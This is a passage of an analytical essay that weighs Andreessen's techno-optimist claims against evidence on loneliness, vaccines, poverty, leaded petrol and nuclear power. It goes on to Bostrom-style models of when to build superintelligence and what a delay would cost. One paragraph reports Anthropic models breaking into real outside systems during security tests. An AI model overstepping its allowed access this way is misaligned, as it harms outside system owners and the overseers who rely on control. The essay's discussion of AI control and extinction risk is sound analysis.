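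- In *No More FOMO* (2018), Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked some of 143 students to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day. After three weeks, these students were less lonely and depressed than those who carried on as usual.
- Sara Czaja and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Social Support for Older Adults Through Technology*, gave some of 300 older people who lived alone a simple computer with email and other online services. After six months they were less lonely than people who had received the same kind of information on paper, but the difference had faded after a year.
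- Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid people to leave one of the two platforms for six weeks. Among more than 35,000 users, happiness, depression and anxiety improved, but only slightly. The researchers did not include loneliness in this measure.

The findings conflict partly because the experiments changed different things. Giving an isolated pensioner email is very different from taking an hour of Instagram away from a student who has friends down the hall. Another difficulty, which Tufekci points out, is that a technology could make everyone lonelier while still helping those who use it well. If a group of friends stops meeting in person because they all have phones, one member who gives up the phone may become lonelier still. Experiments on individuals cannot detect a change that affects the whole group.

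The World Health Organization's 2025 report *From loneliness to social connection* estimates that loneliness affects one person in six and contributes to about 871,000 deaths a year. About 24% of people in low-income countries reported feeling lonely, compared with 11% in high-income countries. Rich countries have far more Internet access, which counts against the idea that the Internet is the main cause of loneliness. But poverty, illness and migration also isolate people, so the difference doesn't show that the Internet is the cure. Avle and Hardy (2024), in *Scholars explain the ideology that says technology is the answer*, argue that social media offered only superficial help because it didn't address underlying causes such as the loss of public spaces. They may be right, but the experiment with older people suggests that even a limited technology can help some of the people who need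 it most.

### Vaccines

Vaccines fit the wording of the refrain better than any other invention in it. Edward Jenner wanted to protect people from smallpox, and in 1796 he found that infection with cowpox, a much milder disease, did so. But smallpox kept killing people for another 180 years, including an estimated 300 million in the twentieth century.

The World Health Organization stepped up its smallpox eradication campaign in 1967, with support from the United States and the Soviet Union. Freeze-dried vaccine survived hot climates, and a cheap forked needle used less vaccine per person. Health workers searched for outbreaks, isolated patients and vaccinated the people around them, so they could stop the disease without vaccinating everyone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly declared the world free of smallpox. Eradication required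 the vaccine, but it also required an organised effort that no market would have paid for in the poorest countries.

COVID-19 vaccines are the best example of a solution invented when it was needed. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. Researchers had already worked for years on messenger RNA and on related coronaviruses, and governments spent billions of dollars on development and advance orders.

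Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved differ widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates 14.4 million in one year, or 19.8 million including deaths missing from official counts. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) estimates about 2.5 million over nearly four years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million.

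The two teams built their estimates in different ways. Watson's group fitted a model of the epidemic to each country's deaths and then ran it again without vaccines. In the second run, the virus spreads through large populations with little immunity, and people do not become more cautious as deaths rise. Ioannidis's group worked with a simpler calculation:

*lives saved = people vaccinated × chance of infection × risk of death if infected × share of deaths the vaccine prevents*

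They did this by age group and assumed a lower risk of death than many earlier studies had. They also assumed that vaccines prevented 75% of deaths before the Omicron variant and 50% afterwards, and they didn't count the deaths prevented because vaccinated people spread the virus less. That omission explains only a small part of the gap, since Watson's group attributed about four-fifths of the lives saved to direct protection. The larger disagreement is over how many people would have caught the virus without vaccines and how many of them would have died.

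The number of lives saved by the vaccines probably lies between Watson's and Ioannidis's estimates. Watson's is probably too high, because without vaccines frightened people would have stayed at home more. Ioannidis's low death rates are hard to reconcile with the losses in some badly hit countries. Even the lowest estimate is more than a million lives. But the vaccines did not prevent the pandemic. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, directly or indirectly.

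HIV is an exception to the line on pandemics, "we invented vaccines". Scientists identified the virus in 1983, and in 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing within about two years. There is still no approved vaccine. HIV mutates quickly and inserts itself into a patient's own cells, and hardly anyone clears it naturally, so researchers have few examples of successful immunity to copy. Antiviral drugs have instead turned a usually fatal infection into a manageable one for people who can get them, and a twice-yearly injection now offers very strong protection against infection. This record better supports the weaker claim that technology can help. It also shows that nobody can tell in advance which solution will work or how long it will take.

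Measles still kills people, although a good vaccine has existed since 1963. Andrew Shattock and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* that measles vaccination accounts for about 94 million of the 154 million lives that vaccines saved over the previous fifty years. The World Health Organization estimates that measles killed 95,000 people in 2024, mostly young children. Preventing outbreaks requires giving two doses to about 95% of children, but only 76% had received both. Some families cannot reach a clinic, and others refuse the vaccine. In November 2025, Canada lost its measles-free status after a year of continuous spread.

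### Poverty

The last line of the refrain is about poverty, which has fallen a great deal but is far from solved. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that a little over 800 million people, about one in ten, lived below the extreme poverty line of $3 a day, down from about 2.3 billion in 1990.

Avle and Hardy, who study technology and society, object that persistent poverty requires a combination of solutions, only some of them technological. They have studied programmes promoting high-tech business in poor communities in Ghana and the United States, and say many of these paid for impressive equipment without addressing the inequality that had left people behind.

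James Pethokoukis, an American policy writer and self-described techno-optimist, defends Andreessen in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* (2023). He argues that the critics overlook why nearly everyone used to be poor. If a country keeps adding workers and machines of the same kind, each addition produces less than the last, so growth eventually slows. Only better technology can keep raising what each worker produces, and therefore incomes, over the long run. But he grants governments a large role in funding basic research that businesses tend to neglect.

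Historical income estimates support Pethokoukis on this point. The Maddison Project estimates that the world produced only about $3 per person per day in 1820, in 2011 prices. Even if people had shared that equally, nearly everyone would have been poor by modern standards. Output per person is now about fifteen times as high, which makes widespread extreme poverty avoidable.

But this also strengthens Avle and Hardy's argument. If the world already produces enough to end extreme poverty, a lack of technology is not the only thing that keeps 800 million people poor. War, bad government and lack of access to land, schools or credit can stop people from using inventions that are decades old. China reduced poverty faster than any other large country, after reforms from 1978 let farmers and businesses sell more of what they produced. They used a great deal of existing technology, much of it from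 abroad, but they needed the change in policy to benefit from it.

Andreessen partly agrees. Shortly after the refrain, he writes that markets are "by far the most effective way" to lift large numbers of people out of poverty, and that incomes rise quickly when repressive governments ease their repression. This account of poverty considers how a society organises itself, which makes it more plausible than the line in the refrain, which mentions only technology.

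## Does the list show that slowing AI would be wrong?

The list doesn't show that slowing AI would be wrong. It gives some reason to think that delaying a useful technology leads to deaths, and the estimated harm from a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution gives more. But whether slowing AI would be wrong depends mostly on how dangerous AI is and whether extra time would make it safer, and a list of past inventions contains almost no evidence about either.

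### From the refrain to "a form of murder"

The refrain does not mention AI. Andreessen turns to AI later in the manifesto, where he calls it "a universal problem solver" and expects it to prevent deaths from causes as varied as disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war. He then writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The reasoning runs roughly like this:

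1. More technology can solve any material problem.
2. AI is a technology that can solve problems of every kind, including those that kill people.
3. So the sooner people have more capable AI, the fewer of them will die.
4. So anyone who slows AI causes deaths.
5. Causing deaths in this way is a form of murder.

The refrain supports only step 1. Step 3 also depends on faster AI not killing more people than it saves. Someone who fears a disaster from rushed AI can accept the first two steps without accepting the third. Andreessen doesn't argue against this fear in the manifesto. He lists "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among his enemies, and calls the principle "deeply immoral" because, he says, it would have prevented nearly all progress since fire.

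He did defend the murder line soon afterwards, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. The interviewer, Pethokoukis, told him that some readers found it extreme, though Pethokoukis himself thought it obviously true. Andreessen cited the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between harms that people see and harms that they don't. People don't see the deaths that occur because a drug came too late, but he considers them "every bit as severe and important" as shootings.

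Andreessen is right that a death from a delayed cure is as bad for the victim as any other. But murder also depends on intent, and a regulator who demands a safety test isn't trying to kill anyone. If delaying a cure were murder, far too many people would be guilty of it. An investor who backs a gambling company instead of medical research also delays some cure, and few people would call that murder.

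Adam Lee objects in OnlySky's *The blind, dangerous enthusiasm of a 'Techno-Optimist'* that Andreessen's line treats a prediction as a certainty. He points out that a communist could just as well accuse anyone who delays the revolution of murder. Andreessen's argument doesn't need certainty, though. If AI will probably save millions of people, delaying it has a large expected death toll. But anyone who counts AI's probable benefits also has to count its possible harms, including a small chance of a very large one.

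### Who has used the argument

The list appears in the manifesto, and the reposted podcast by Horowitz and Andreessen directs listeners to the full text. Elsewhere, Andreessen and others who oppose slowing AI have mostly used the same reasoning, or reached the same conclusion, without the list.

In the interview with Pethokoukis, Andreessen argued from fire and nuclear power. He also explained calls for AI regulation by comparing their supporters to those of Prohibition in the United States. He said "Baptists" sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while "bootleggers" are big companies that want rules only they can afford to follow. By July 2024 his emphasis had moved from saving lives to competition. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies the greatest threat to startups and said startups were essential to American supremacy in technology.

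The firm has also spent money to promote its views. According to Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, it helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, and successfully pushed for an executive order intended to weaken state AI laws. Johnston's article, a critical survey of the firm's investments for a watchdog group, is about this influence, not Andreessen's refrain.

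In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists his three proposals: outside evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards and limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to bring in authoritarian governments. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the opposite advice, "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). Huang's advice matches Andreessen's conclusion but doesn't rely on his list of inventions.

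Accelerationists might call Amodei a decel, but he accepts most of what Andreessen says about the benefits of AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He wants to slow AI down because he believes work on preventing its risks cannot keep up. Andreessen could call him a bootlegger, since a leading company might gain from rules that keep out smaller rivals. That is a reason to examine the rules closely, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real, just as Andreessen's investments don't settle whether his examples are true.

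Others want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards exist. An argument against a permanent ban does not necessarily apply to a year of extra testing, yet Andreessen condemns "any deceleration".

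### Leaded petrol and nuclear power

Andreessen's list leaves out inventions that did great harm. Lee, writing in OnlySky, names leaded petrol, lead paint, asbestos, radium watches and CFCs. Leaded petrol fits Andreessen's formula. In the 1920s, engineers at General Motors had a problem of engine knock, so they invented leaded petrol. Doctors warned early on that it could poison the public, but companies sold it anyway, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. A long delay in the 1920s would have spared many children from brain damage. Slowing a technology can therefore save lives, depending on the technology.

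A defender can reasonably reply that the refrain was never meant to show that every invention is good. People did find substitutes for lead and asbestos, and Andreessen told Pethokoukis that technologies are "double-edged swords" whose risks people should deal with as they go. But dealing with the risks of lead and CFCs required governments to restrict products that were already making money.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to the selection for a different reason. He argues that Silicon Valley has made promises like these since the 1990s, so people can now judge those promises by their results. The record is mixed, as the Internet's effect on isolation shows.

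Andreessen's own example of what the critics leave out is nuclear power. He calls the failure to build it widely perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. President Nixon wanted a thousand American nuclear plants, and Andreessen told Pethokoukis that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then approved no new plant for 40 years. The gap between construction approvals was about 34 years, from 1978 to 2012, and strict regulation was not the only cause. Power companies cancelled many orders in the 1970s because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and building costs rose.

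Even so, this is his best historical evidence. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so fear of reactors probably led to many deaths. His other energy example, the millions of people who die each year from the smoke of wood fires in their homes, is weaker. Most of these people already have electricity. They lack an affordable way to cook without smoke, and more reactors in America would not have given them one.

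The examples of nuclear power and leaded petrol support the view that the harm from moving too slowly or too quickly depends on the technology, but they don't show which of the two AI more closely resembles.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Most people survived leaded petrol and could remove the lead once they understood the damage, but nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone. The historical record is also a poor guide to such mistakes, because any society that can look back on its inventions has survived them all. Having survived many inventions is some evidence that most are not deadly, but it is weak evidence that a new kind of technology is safe.

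A person can therefore admire the inventions on the list and still worry about AI. Nate Silver, the statistician and election forecaster, accepts most of Andreessen's manifesto but not its stance on AI risk.

Andreessen replied to Pethokoukis that all new technologies bring risks, beginning with fire, which keeps people warm and also burns down houses. "Technology is a tool", he said. "We are in charge of the tool." That is mostly true of fire, but applying it to advanced AI assumes that people will stay in control of it, and his critics' main fear is that they won't.

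Some evidence supports that doubt. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that they weren't. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless but found no attempt to conceal it. The incidents show that developers don't yet have reliable control of their systems, but they fall far short of showing that AI will kill everyone. Anthropic also found the fault and published it while the damage was still limited, which is how Andreessen expects people to deal with risk.

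A better reply is that doing without advanced AI also involves irreversible losses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that humanity already faces some risk of extinction from other causes, a risk that AI might reduce. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. On this view, both courses are dangerous, and people need numerical estimates of the dangers to compare them.

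### What would a year's delay cost?

The following example is illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose that AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, roughly a tenth of all deaths, and that a slowdown postpones this whole benefit by one year. Suppose also that the slowdown gives researchers time to make human extinction a little less likely. For the 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay breaks even when:

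*cut in extinction risk = lives lost to the delay ÷ people alive = 6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points*

To save as many lives as the delay would lose, the year of extra work would have to reduce the risk by about one chance in 1,370. If it reduced the risk from 5% to 4.9%, it would save 8.2 million lives on average, while 6 million people would die because of the delay. If it reduced the risk only to 4.95%, it would save 4.1 million, and the delay would do more harm than good.

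The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 points |
| AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year | 0.76 points |
| The slowdown holds back only a tenth of the benefit | 0.007 points |
| Count years of life: 10 for each death prevented, 40 for each person lost to extinction | 0.02 points |
| Also count 82 billion people who might live in the future | 0.007 points |
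| The delay does not reduce the risk at all | None: the delay costs 6 million lives |

The last row matters most to the accelerationist case. If safety research makes no progress during the delay, or if less careful developers catch up, people die because of the delay and nothing is gained. The row on future people matters most to the case for slowing AI, although philosophers disagree about whether preventing someone from existing is a loss comparable to a death.

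The same calculation also limits how long a delay can be worthwhile, because each further year has to reduce the risk of extinction by another 0.07 percentage points. If the total risk is 1%, even removing it completely would justify waiting only about 14 years, or a little over one year if AI would prevent every death. The calculation depends on an estimate of the risk, which nobody can measure to within a tenth of a percentage point.

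Estimates of the lives AI might save are also uncertain, but the evidence that AI can solve very hard problems has become much stronger since Andreessen wrote. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, in December 2026. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

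These results make "universal problem solver" seem much more plausible than it did in 2023. But new treatments, unlike proofs, have to be tested on patients, and a correct diagnosis saves a life only if the patient can get treatment. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of human level would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Hospitals could also still use existing models during a slowdown in building more capable ones. Both points suggest that a year's delay would lose less than the whole yearly benefit, at least at first.

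### The case for a short wait

Bostrom's paper is the most careful recent version of the argument that delay kills. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability of disaster *x*, launching immediately raises life expectancy if:

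*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x must be below about 97%*

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33%. People also care about more than living longer on average. As Bostrom notes, few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot.

This model also compares launching now with never launching. If people can instead wait while safety research reduces the risk, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research moves very fast and pointless if it moves very slowly. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, because the possible centuries of extra life then count for less.

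In his later models, the best course is generally to move quickly until developers have human-level AI, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Researchers could learn more during the pause because they would have the actual system to study, and they could use test results to decide when to launch. So some delay is often best even in a model that ignores future generations and assumes AI would add more than a thousand years to people's lives. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that any deceleration is a form of murder.

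The economist Charles Jones got a similarly mixed result from a 2024 model, which Bostrom summarises. Jones asked how long a society should run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Little risk is worth taking if AI mostly makes rich people richer, but people should accept much more if it also helps them live longer.

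In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the acceleration he sees in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, another critic expected people to quote the paper as general support for speed and forget its assumptions. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's narrow stance as his overall view. The paper makes no policy recommendations.

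### Which technology should come first?

If Andreessen is right that more technology can solve any material problem, then it can also solve the problem of dangerous AI. The technology needed is alignment, a way to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Alignment has not been solved yet, and Andreessen's list gives no reason to build more powerful AI before it is.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for choosing which technologies to speed up in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to the manifesto. He shares Andreessen's general enthusiasm for technology but considers AI unusual because it could cause human extinction. He proposes "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". It would speed up technologies that make it easier for people to protect themselves than to attack others, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and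 more secure software. His plan is difficult to dismiss as hostility to progress because it calls for more invention.

Andreessen's general answer to plans like this is that no central authority knows enough to steer an economy. This is a serious objection to officials trying to pick the best medical AI company. It is less persuasive when applied to safety research, because a company that prevents a catastrophe earns little from the billions of people it protects. Markets tend to underinvest in such work, as they did in crop varieties for poor farmers.

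Timing is a harder problem for those who want safety to come first. If the most useful alignment research requires very capable systems, a slowdown now would improve safety less than the same slowdown later. Bostrom warns that people who saw no benefit from an early pause might refuse a later one. A badly designed pause could also push AI development into secret projects or less careful countries, or become permanent. Amodei replies that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, so time to work on the risks is already running short.
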